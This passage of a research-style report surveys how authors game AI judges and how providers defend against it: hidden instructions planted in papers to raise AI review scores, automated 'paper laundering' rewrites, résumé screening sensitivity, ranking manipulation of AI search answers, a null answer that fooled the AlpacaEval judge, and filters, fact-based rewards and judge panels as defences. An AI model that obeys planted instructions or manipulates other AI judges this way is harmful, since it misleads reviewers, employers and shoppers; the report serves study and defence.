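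The count of 18 is a minimum, since authors can hide an instruction in the version they send to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. It is also unclear how often the trick works. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

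### Rewriting a paper for the reviewer

An author can also raise AI scores without hiding anything. In a method Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering", a model receives the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, then rewrites the paper without human supervision for about 25 cents. They tried this on 60 ICLR papers with different combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, and AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

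The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Some edits went beyond word choice, and most of those added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The papers' abstracts and introductions also became more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 would mean identical.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a larger test in *Review Arcade*, using 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for leading language technology conferences. About two-thirds of the papers had been accepted. Before trying to game the AI reviewers, Hatzel and colleagues checked how well six models agreed with human reviewers under five prompts.

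The human reviewers often disagreed, and their overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26. The correlation between the models' scores and human scores, averaged over the prompts, was similar, at between 0.17 and 0.28. But these figures overstate how well the models agreed with people, because when a paper had several human reviews, the researchers compared the model's score with the closest human score.

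The models look less accurate when measured by the size of their errors. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and a rule that gave every paper 2.5 would have missed the average human score by 0.68 points. The best combination of model and prompt missed it by 0.65. When errors were averaged over the prompts, all six models did worse than the rule.

Individual models also scored the same paper inconsistently. Four of them reviewed every paper three times with the same prompt. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they differed by more than half a point for 22.1%. No single prompt worked best for every model. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4 mini's scores differed from the human average by 0.58 points with its best prompt and by 0.88 on average across all five prompts.

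For the gaming test, the model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then edited it in response to its own review, for up to ten rounds. The researchers gave it three sets of instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic edits. The second, based on the prompt from Baumann and colleagues, neither forbade larger changes nor asked for them. The third allowed anything that might help, including made-up evidence. As a baseline, the model reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

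| | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No edits** | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| **Prompt based on Baumann and colleagues** | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| **Anything allowed** | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| **Cosmetic edits only** | 22% | 42% | 36% |

The paper's main result is that 36% of papers scored higher after ten rounds of cosmetic edits. But 27% scored higher without any edits, because the model's scores vary between readings. Cosmetic editing therefore added about nine percentage points to the share of papers that scored higher and took about six off the share that scored lower.

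Allowing the model to fabricate evidence brought no further gain. The model mostly used this permission to add details about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training discouraged outright invention, or that the additions clashed with the rest of the paper.

The prompt based on the one from Baumann and colleagues also had little effect. The result (p = 0.012) missed Hatzel and colleagues' unusually strict significance threshold of 0.001, though it would pass the customary 0.05. Two differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. Hatzel and colleagues removed the parts of the prompt that might lead to substantive changes, and they used a small open model, while Baumann and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

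### Did the papers get better?

Neither study had people review the edited versions, so neither shows whether the edits also help human readers. In Review Arcade, the successful cosmetic edits were largely clarifications and reorganized passages, which may help them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, that a higher score for the same science shows only that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation. The higher score doesn't show whether the writing became clearer or manipulated the reviewer.

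Researchers could test whether the editing improves papers by randomly giving human reviewers either the original or the edited version. If people also preferred the edited papers, the editing would count at least partly as improvement.

Both studies also edited each paper as if no other authors were editing theirs. If all authors edit their papers, the effect on a conference depends on whether editing helps weak papers more than strong ones.

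Review Arcade suggests that cosmetic editing narrows the gap in AI scores between accepted and rejected papers. Editing raised the scores of 42% of rejected papers and lowered those of 19%. Among accepted papers, it raised 33% and lowered 24%. When papers were rescored without edits, roughly as many scores fell as rose in both groups. Rejected papers may simply have had more bad writing to fix, but the gap shrinks either way. If this also happens when everyone edits, AI scores will become a poorer guide to which papers deserve acceptance, even if all the papers are easier to read.

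### When overload makes reviewers delegate

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how such growth could change research when authors and reviewers adapt to each other.

In the model, authors choose between exploratory research, which may or may not impress reviewers, and acceptance-oriented research, designed to get through review. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. A careful reviewer may still use an AI model to check a proof, and a tired person who only skims a paper is doing proxy assessment even without one.

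In the paper's illustrative example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author, an exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce and an acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1. The chance of acceptance and the author's expected gain are:

| | Careful assessment | Proxy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory paper** | 65%, gain 0.45 | 45%, gain 0.25 |
| **Acceptance-oriented paper** | 45%, gain 0.35 | 65%, gain 0.55 |

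If y is the share of reviews that use proxies, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of

−0.1 + 0.4y,

so it pays better once more than a quarter of reviews are proxy assessments. Reviewers face a similar choice. Acceptance-oriented authors add to the reviewing load, which makes the time that proxies save more valuable. If x is the share of such authors, proxy assessment has an advantage of

−0.2 + 0.4x,

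so it pays better once they make up more than half of all authors.

Authors and reviewers gradually move toward whichever strategy benefits them more. The system can settle in a careful state, where all authors explore and all reviewers assess carefully, or a proxy state, where all authors write for acceptance and all reviewers use proxies. If the share of authors writing for acceptance and the share of reviewers using proxies both start below their thresholds, the system ends in the careful state. If both start above, it ends in the proxy state. If only one starts above, the result depends on how far each group is from its threshold and which group adapts faster. Of the 1,681 starting points Liu and colleagues tried, 532 led to the careful state when both groups adapted at the same speed, 642 when reviewers adapted four times as fast as authors, and 462 when reviewers adapted a quarter as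 fast.

Once the proxy state is established, nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. Reviewers don't reward an author who returns to exploratory work, and a reviewer who returns to careful assessment has a heavier workload.

A loss of scientific value would not show up in the number of accepted papers, because 65% of submissions are accepted in both states. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls 40%, from 0.65 to 0.39. This result depends on the assumed 60%. If acceptance-oriented papers were instead worth 20% more than exploratory ones, the proxy state would be better.

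A conference can push the system back by auditing. Suppose it pays for careful assessments that decide a share a of all submissions. Proxy reviewers then decide only part of the rest, and the advantage of acceptance-oriented work becomes

−0.1 + 0.4(1 − a)y.

When every volunteer reviewer uses proxies, y is 1, and the conference has to audit more than 75% of submissions before exploration becomes the better strategy. Smaller audits can be enough for a community near the dividing line, but they may fail once the proxy state is entrenched. Giving careful reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2 would also work. The support can be temporary if it lasts until the two groups' new habits sustain each other.

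The 75% comes from invented numbers and is sensitive to how much work the papers take. If acceptance-oriented papers took as much work as exploratory ones, auditing just over half of the submissions would be enough. If they took no work, even auditing every submission would leave authors indifferent between the two kinds of research. If AI makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to write, more auditing is therefore needed, unless AI reduces the work of exploratory papers by the same amount.

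Some evidence supports the separate links in this cycle. The ICML reviewers who broke the rules on using language models often blamed their workload, which fits the cycle. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments. However, when AAAI's submissions doubled, it nearly tripled the size of its committee, so more papers don't have to mean more work for each reviewer, though new recruits may be less experienced. Wang and colleagues find good evidence that AI has increased the number of papers produced and automated parts of reviewing, but they note that single studies rarely observe a complete sequence of adaptation and response.

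### The tailored proposal before and after ChatGPT

The hiring evidence covers a longer period. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used a language model to grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job post.

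Before ChatGPT, applicants took an average of only a minute and a half to read a post and apply, but even that small effort was informative. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average grade of a proposal** | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| **Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a markedly better proposal** | $26 | $15 |
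| **Change in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point** | +1.7 percentage points | none |

"Markedly better" here means better by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely grades vary. Proposals from the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9, a grade that few workers had reached before. Among these proposals, those that workers spent longer on had lower grades, so a good proposal was no longer a sign of effort by the worker.

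Grades varied even more widely after ChatGPT than before. Employers could tell the proposals apart, but they could infer much less about the workers from the differences.

Many other things changed in these years, including the number of applications per job, which roughly doubled. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. The shift in hiring from abler to less able workers described earlier comes from this simulation. Ratings and other visible characteristics couldn't replace the proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Abler workers also tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they lost out when applicants competed mainly on price.

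In the simulation, average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent effort on writing proposals. The most able workers lost the most. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because it assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas real employers still gave them some weight.

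The employers on Freelancer.com were mostly people, and the platform ranked applications mainly by the applicant's reputation, not by the text. The study therefore shows that application text lost its value as a signal, but it doesn't show applicants optimizing for an AI judge.

### When a model reads the résumé

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested language models as résumé screeners. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five forms, including a wordier version, one with AI-polished prose and one with a garbled layout. An automatic check rejected versions that added skills or dropped required facts. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately.

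Llama 3.1, the most accurate model, scored the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time. Yet 29.6% of its comparisons between two candidates came out differently when the presentation changed but the qualifications didn't. For the other models, the figure ranged from 28.5% to 45.6% in their main tests.

A changed result in these figures can correct a mistake as well as cause one, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change. A fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, for whom such moves matter little. The test also changed the form of both candidates' résumés together, so it shows that presentation affects the scores, but not how much one applicant would gain by polishing a résumé while a rival did nothing. Scores from larger commercial screening systems may vary less.

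A screening model may also favor text that resembles its own. Chen and Xiao cite a 2025 paper by Xu, Li and Jiang on models that prefer AI-written résumés. The paper-laundering experiment also suggests such a preference, since GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for GPT's rewrites more than Claude did. But Baumann and colleagues used only GPT models to rewrite, so GPT reviewers might respond more to any rewriting. Testing the reviewers on Claude's rewrites would show which explanation is right.

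If models prefer their own writing, applicants who use the same model as the employer have an advantage unrelated to the job.

### Screening applicants who have AI help

An employer could respond by ignoring whatever applicants can polish. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show when that is close to the best policy. In their model, the employer sees each applicant's record, such as credentials and work history, but has to infer other qualities from material that the applicant writes. Applicants can exaggerate at a cost, which depends on

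exaggeration ÷ manipulation ability.

Suppose an employer requires a score of 80 on a take-home assignment. An applicant whose honest score is 75 and whose manipulation ability is 5 has to exaggerate by 5, so the ratio of exaggeration to ability is 1. An applicant with an honest score of 60 and an ability of 40 has to exaggerate by 20, but the ratio is only 0.5, so the weaker applicant can reach 80 more easily.

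Qian and Yu prove that the best policy approaches hiring on the record alone as applicants with the same record differ more in their ability to manipulate. "Best" here takes into account the burden on applicants as well as the quality of the hires. The muddled-information result described earlier is similar, but this proof covers every possible screening rule, including rules that use lotteries.

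Employers can recover a little of the lost information. Qian and Yu propose hiring applicants with strong records without asking them to write anything, and letting some of the others compete for a few places through an assignment. Employers who ignore the effort they demand of applicants may do much worse. They can end up hiring almost the same people as they would on records alone, while setting assignments that take so much effort that the job is barely worth it to applicants.

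The proof assumes that manipulation ability is unrelated to the hidden qualities the employer wants. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, which would violate that assumption. The result also depends on differences in applicants' manipulation abilities growing, but AI could shrink those differences if all applicants used the same tool.

Hiring based on track records puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which a firm finds it costly to evaluate applicants closely. As AI makes application materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. A fairly inexpensive intermediate test can give them another chance. This could affect many people, since workers who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 12.5% of applications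 there before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterward.

However, writing help doesn't always make applications less useful. Qian and Yu also describe an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which a tool that corrected applicants' writing, without generating new text, led to more hiring because it made their résumés clearer. If that explanation is right, employers need not be disappointed with the people they hire, since the tool revealed skills that bad writing had hidden.

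The two findings may be compatible. Before ChatGPT, the employers that Galdin and Silbert studied would pay more for a proposal that responded to their specific job, but showed no clear willingness to pay for general qualities such as good grammar and a professional tone. A tool that writes the whole proposal also does the tailoring, but one that only corrects grammar leaves that to the applicant and so needn't destroy the signal those employers relied on.

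## Defences tested in models and experiments

A provider that knows which features authors use to game its judge can penalize pages that have them, but good pages often have them too. A careful camera maker cites laboratory tests because it ran them, so a penalty for citing tests hurts that maker along with its imitators.

### When the best penalty is none

Xu and colleagues calculate how strong such a penalty should be. In their model, a penalty takes visibility away from manipulated pages, but it also hurts good pages if quality and manipulation tend to occur together. The best strength is

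α* = max{0, (B − μβρσ₁σ₂) / (Q + γ)}

where

- α* is the strength of the best penalty
- B is how much visibility manipulated pages lose per unit of penalty while the penalty is small
- μ is how much the provider cares about not hurting good pages
- β is how strongly the engine favors quality
- ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of quality and manipulation across pages
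- Q is how quickly the penalty loses its effect as it grows
- γ is how costly the provider finds a heavy-handed defence in itself.

The top of the fraction is the benefit of a small penalty minus the harm it does to good pages. If the harm is larger, the provider does best with no penalty at all. Suppose B is 1, Q + γ is 2 and μβσ₁σ₂ is 2. The best penalty is then (1 − 2ρ) / 2, or zero if that is negative:

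| Correlation between quality and manipulation | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| **−0.25** | 0.75 |
| **0** | 0.50 |
| **0.25** | 0.25 |
| **0.5 or more** | 0 |

The formula is an approximation for small penalties. It also treats the correlation as fixed, but the correlation can change as authors adapt. In the 20-round simulation described earlier, the link between quality and the features of winning pages weakened by almost half within five rounds. A penalty that does more harm than good while a trick is new may therefore become worthwhile once weaker authors have copied the trick.

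### A reward for checkable facts

A penalty gives authors a reason to hide their gaming but no reason to improve their pages. Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward. A language model compares each edited page with its earlier version and counts the facts, figures and named sources that the edit made more prominent and that the earlier version supports. In their example, a page about earbuds earns credit for three facts: the battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight. It earns nothing for "expert-recommended" or "industry-leading", which the earlier version does not support. The credit is

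λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of facts),

where λ sets the strength of the reward and the cap limits what an author can earn by piling up facts.

The provider subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which builds on the defence in the five-round simulation described earlier. A page's suspicion score is how closely it matches the typical gaming edits the defence has learned, multiplied by how much the page has recently changed. The engine receives a warning about these edits and reads the pages in order, starting with the lowest score after the subtraction. It can still use every page.

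For example, suppose each fact earns 0.1, the cap is 0.3 and λ is 1:

| | Suspicion | Credit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light edit that brings out three facts** | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Page with no edits** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Promotional edit that brings out three facts** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Promotional edit with no supported facts** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The system rewards changes, so an author who stated every fact clearly from the start gets no credit. An author could exploit this by first publishing a page with the facts buried in the last paragraph, then moving them up later.

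### How well the reward worked

Xu and colleagues tested the system on shopping, general and research questions, with small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic writing the answers. They compared it with three simpler defences: warning the engine about suspicious pages, removing those pages, and deleting typical promotional phrases. On their main measure, the reward system beat the best of the three by an average of 12.1 percentage points, ranging from 2.2 to 24.1 depending on the questions and the engine. It also did best against each of five rewriting methods in the shopping test.

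The main measure is hard to interpret, however, because it adds two percentages: the share of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence removes, and the change in the page's visibility from before the rewrite with the defence in place. In the shopping test with Google's model, the published figures imply that a page with a visibility of 100 before rewriting had about 119 after rewriting without a defence and 102 with the reward system. The defence removed 14.4% of the 119, and the author kept a gain of 2.2%, for a total of 16.6 points. With the simple warning, the page went from 100 before rewriting to 101 without the defence and 98 with it. The warning had little gain to remove because those rewrites barely raised visibility even without it.

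If a rewrite does not raise visibility when there is no defence, the two parts of the measure always cancel out, even if the defence is excellent. The 12.1 points therefore partly reflect what authors wrote under each defence. Authors also gained little visibility by writing better pages, and in eight of the nine combinations of questions and engines they ended up slightly less visible than before. Xu and colleagues treat changes of up to five points as no change, but an author who foresaw this result might not bother to rewrite.

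Direct measures of quality support the reward system more clearly, though the gains are smaller. In the shopping test, an AI grader scored the rewritten pages 0.820 for factual accuracy under the reward system, compared with 0.778 to 0.788 under the other defences. The answers improved less, averaging 0.520 for quality compared with 0.506 to 0.515.

The system needed both the suspicion score and the reward. Authors collected the reward and kept manipulating when there was no suspicion score. Removing the reward leaves only the warning defence, which authors soon learned to get around.

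The system also needs an earlier version of each page, so a new page can't earn the reward. The paid network in China worked mainly by publishing new articles from new accounts. If a page's earlier version is false, the author gets credit for repeating the falsehood more prominently. When the researchers let the fact-checking model rely on outside pages instead, authors created pages to support claims they had made up, and the model missed many unsupported claims.

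The model that counts facts is a second AI judge, and authors can write for it too, for example by splitting one fact into several. Three different models gave more credit to rewrites made under the reward system than to those made under the warning, which suggests the count does not depend on one model's quirks. But those authors had not specifically tried to inflate the count.

### Which texts get past a filter

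Providers can also try to detect manipulated text directly. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of changing a product or document description so that a language model ranks it higher. They tested three filters:

- A keyword filter looks for promotional phrases such as "top choice".
- A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict, such as strings of random-looking words.
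- An AI judge decides whether a description tries to influence a ranking instead of informing a buyer.

The perplexity filter could detect only strings that attackers had optimized using the ranking model's internal weights. Fluent rewrites passed because they were easier to predict than the originals. The table shows how much ranking gain survived the other two filters, on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. The researchers set the AI judge to flag 6% of the original texts, the same share that the keyword filter flagged.

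| | Gain without a filter | Edits the AI judge flags | Gain left after the AI judge | Gain left after the keyword filter | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimized strings (StealthRank)** | 0.031 | 100% | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| **Text refined by querying the ranker** | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| **Several style changes combined** | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
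| **Added statistics** | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| **Authoritative tone** | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

For the combined style changes and the authoritative tone, the judge missed over 90% of the edits that moved a description to first place. Using both filters helped because they caught different texts, but together they also flagged about 10% of the originals. The judge was a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might do better.

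A filter can also look for specific kinds of persuasion. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score each listing for five kinds: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. The filter detected 89.6% of texts that used reasoning to recommend a product and 96.2% of fake reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. But it caught only 2% to 3% of rewrites that added statistics or a confident tone, and it missed nearly all the listings that described a product as suitable for every buyer. The paper's listed affiliations include TopCited, a company that already uses the system.

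### What false alarms cost

Even with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, a filter can flag more honest listings than manipulated ones if manipulation is rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 listings and 1% of them are manipulated. A filter that catches 93% of those would correctly flag 930 listings and wrongly flag 1,188 honest ones. If 10% of listings were manipulated, it would flag 9,300 correctly and 1,080 wrongly.

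The false-positive rate can also change from one market to another. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of the original texts in four collections, but the same threshold flagged 43% of the original texts in a fifth. A provider that tested its filter on electronics might not know how many honest furniture sellers it would penalize.

Martinez argues that a strict filter may penalize small publishers that legitimately describe their products, while a lenient one favors those that can produce text in bulk. Martinez does not measure either effect, but the reasoning is plausible. A large brand that loses one page has others, and the model may already have information about the brand from training, whereas a small seller's only listing may be the model's only source of information about that seller.

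Yu and colleagues compared a filter that moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking with two defences applied to every listing, paraphrasing and truncation. All three stopped most attacks, but paraphrasing and truncation pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the filter. The filter also recorded why it flagged each listing, which gives a wrongly accused seller a specific reason to contest.

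Some defences may penalize honest rewriting by design. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied rewrites that kept the original facts, so fact-checking could not expose them. The researchers trained a ranking model to place the original version of a page, and other relevant pages, above the rewritten one. They also gave the answering model written advice based on earlier successes and failures. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.32% to 6.20%. A perplexity filter reduced it only to 50.03%.

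The answers still drew on honest pages and were about as good as before. But the researchers counted every use of the rewritten page as a successful attack, even though its facts were accurate and the engine might have cited the original too. An author who had only made a page clearer could therefore lose citations that the unedited page would have earned. This defence would discourage improvement as well as gaming, whereas Xu and colleagues try to reward improvement.

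### When documents vote

Another approach is to compare the documents with one another. A false page may closely match the user's question but have little in common with the other pages. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to remove such pages before a model writes its answer.

Their system retrieves ten documents, twice as many as the model will read, and links those that resemble each other. In the version that worked best, the strength of a link is

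max{0, similarity to each other − 0.4 × combined similarity to the question}.

Suppose two honest pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 each to the question. Their link is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0, or 0.4. A false page with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.35 to one of the honest pages gets no link to that page, because 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4 is below zero. The pages then pass scores along their links, much as in Google's original ranking method, and the model reads the five that score highest.

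Zheng and colleagues planted one false document per question and tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the document's answer. On a set of ordinary factual questions, their defence cut the success rate of one attack from 55.7% to 3.0% and that of another from 98% to 2%. It worked less well on questions that required combining facts from several documents, because the right documents may have little in common. Without an attack, the defence reduced accuracy on those questions from 64% to 50%.

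The method assumes that manipulated documents are a minority. That is reasonable when there is a single attacker, but it may not hold when many authors write for the same judge. If nine of the ten camera sellers copy the same invented laboratory test, their listings will support one another, and the honest seller's listing will be the outlier. In competitions between authors, documents grew more alike as the losers copied the winner, so this defence could become less reliable as gaming becomes more common.

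### Randomness, secrecy and changing criteria

A provider can also make its judge harder to predict. Randomness makes gaming less profitable, but it may take a great deal of it to stop cheap tricks. In the earlier example, a recommendation was worth $100 a day, each camera seller had a one-in-five chance of getting one, and a $5 trick made it nearly certain. Suppose the assistant now ignores the listings and picks at random for a share r of its recommendations. The first seller to use the trick then gains

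$80 × (1 − r) − $5,

which is still a profit unless at least 94% of recommendations are random. If the trick cost $40 a day, 50% would be enough. Randomness can therefore discourage gaming that takes real effort, but language models make most rewriting cheap, and every random recommendation ignores what the shopper needs.

A more modest option is to limit the influence of any single feature. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) connects the stability of rankings to regularization, a standard way to keep the weights in a scoring formula small. An edit that raises a feature by 0.1 adds 1 point to the score if the feature's weight is 10, but only 0.2 if the weight is 2. If the feature was a good sign of quality, reducing its weight also loses the provider some useful information.

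Secrecy helps against some attackers more than others. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, most attackers did not know the instructions that the ranking model would receive. Even those who had the model's internal weights gained at most 0.031 on the scale from last place to first. The six best rewriting styles gained 0.079 to 0.125 without access to the model, because they relied on features that many models favor. Attackers who could query the live ranker gained the most, 0.179, while the same attacking model gained 0.053 without feedback. They used an average of 74 ranker responses per product, so a limit on queries would have to be strict to prevent this.

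The same tests suggest that optimized text can lose much of its advantage when a provider changes its criteria. The same texts gained 0.25 under one set of ranking instructions but only 0.05 under another. The second set-up also used a different format and combined results from ten product orders, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change. Fluent text kept more of its gain when the model changed. Text refined on Llama gained 0.179 there, 0.160 on a Qwen model, 0.187 on a Mistral model and 0.096 on GPT-4o mini.

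Hiding or changing the criteria also makes it harder for honest authors to learn what to improve. A provider can safely disclose its criteria if the best way to game them is to do what the provider wants. When Xu and colleagues told the simulated author exactly how the reward for facts worked, their system did worse than before but still clearly better than the warning.

### Several judges instead of one

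Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result on the harm from a shared judge comes from a model in which firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. If all the firms use the same ranking, the second firm to choose gets the applicant ranked second, even if the ranking is mistaken. Ranking applicants independently lets the second firm add new evidence about those who are left.

A provider could try to get independent opinions by asking several models to vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of chatbot answers where the better one was known. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. More capable models shared more of their errors. The table compares three other panels:

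| | Judges | Equivalent independent judges, first dataset | Majority correct, first dataset | Majority correct, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small open models** | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| **GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5** | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| **Six leading commercial models and five open ones** | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the most independent information but did not always produce the best verdicts. On the first dataset, the weaker models slightly diluted the stronger models' votes. On the second, where the stronger models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

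Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained a similar result with nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence related to another, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On another dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, below the best single model's 84.2%. Giving better judges more weight recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

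Neither study let authors rewrite their texts to win over a panel. Authors who could would look for tricks that worked on most of the judges, so a panel might provide even less protection than it did in these tests. Using different kinds of checks may help more than adding models. The keyword filter and the AI judge caught different texts. In the tests by Li and colleagues with GPT-5.5, the ranking model and the written advice each reduced attack success from 45% to 10% when used alone, and to 5% when used together. If their failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about 2%, so even these two defences shared some weaknesses.

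### Giving the score less to decide

Authors have less reason to game an AI score that has little effect on acceptance. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose that conferences use AI rankings only to assign extra human reviewers. A model compares papers in pairs, and those it ranks near the acceptance line get one more review. The people who decide on acceptance never see the ranking.

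An author who fooled this judge would change only the number of reviewers, which is worth much less than an acceptance. The benefit to the conference is also small. From a sample of 1,000 papers, the researchers estimate that at a conference with 30,000 submissions, the method would improve about 24 decisions and reduce the number of reviewers needed for 30% of submissions. The uncertainty in just one of their estimates means the number of improved decisions could range from about 3 to 45. This approach would be hard to use in a shopping assistant, because shoppers use the assistant to make the choice for them.

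### A leaderboard that rewarded length

AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard for chatbots, has already been gamed and corrected. A language model compared each chatbot's answers with a reference model's and picked the better ones. It tended to pick longer answers, so developers could raise a chatbot's score by making it wordier.

In 2024 the leaderboard's maintainers introduced a statistical correction for answer length. They modeled how the judge's choices depended on the difference in length between two answers, then estimated what it would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. This made length a much less effective way to climb the leaderboard, but later that year other researchers showed that a program giving the same meaningless answer to every question could still win most of its comparisons. The answer contained text that made the judge misidentify what it was comparing.

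Yu and colleagues produced a smaller version of this cycle in their experiments. The manipulated listings were much longer than the honest ones, so a length check worked almost as well as the persuasion filter. When the researchers cut the manipulative text so that the listings were no longer than honest ones, the length check did no better than chance. But the shortened listings were also much less effective, reaching the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions.

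## What providers and other gatekeepers have done in practice

Providers rarely disclose which defences they use, but they publish rules for authors. On May 15, 2026, Google widened its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Those responses include AI Overviews (summaries above ordinary search results) and AI Mode (a chat version of search). Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists the change as a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) notes that it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

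### What Google bans and what it allows

Several practices that Google classes as spam are also ways to game an AI judge:

- hiding text from readers, for example by printing it in white on white
- generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a model writes them
- buying links, or giving someone a product in return for a write-up that links to it
- sending Google automated queries to check rankings

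The last ban makes it harder to study the judge. Attackers who could query the live ranker gained the most in the ranking attacks described earlier, and GEO firms also rely on such queries.

Google still lets authors optimize. In May 2026 it also published a guide to appearing in its AI features, with advice to write valuable and unique content (Google, 2026). Google's search quality team had already accepted AI-written text unless the text's main purpose is to manipulate rankings (Sullivan and Nelson, 2023). Google allows paid links if the publisher tags them as sponsored, and pages with affiliate links if the pages add something of their own, such as product tests.

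A rule about purpose is hard to apply because Google can't see why someone made an edit. A camera seller who adds the battery life to a listing may want both to inform shoppers and to rank higher. Google's list of spam practices also has no entry for companies that rank their own products first, though Google reserves the right to act against any type of spam it detects.

Google may lower the ranking of sites that break its rules or remove them from its results, either automatically or after a human review. It warns that a site that fixes its problems may have to wait months for its automated systems to recognize this. The harm therefore depends on how much the author relies on the site or account. A shop that earns $500 a day through Google would lose about $90,000 if it disappeared from the results for six months, whereas a GEO firm that loses an account it opened last week can open another.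 Google threatens broader penalties against anyone who creates new sites to continue a violation, but it first has to recognize that the owner is the same.

### Enforcement since the summer

Google uses the term "spam update" for a notable improvement to its automated spam detection. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists one such update in 2025 and four in the first nine months of 2026. The August update ran from August 18 to 21. The September update was still under way on October 6, when Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Three Hit October 4*, inferred from ranking swings that it was nearly over.

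Outsiders are mostly guessing at what these updates targeted. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that the August update hit mass-produced AI pages. Site owners can see that their traffic fell, but not which rule or signal caused it.

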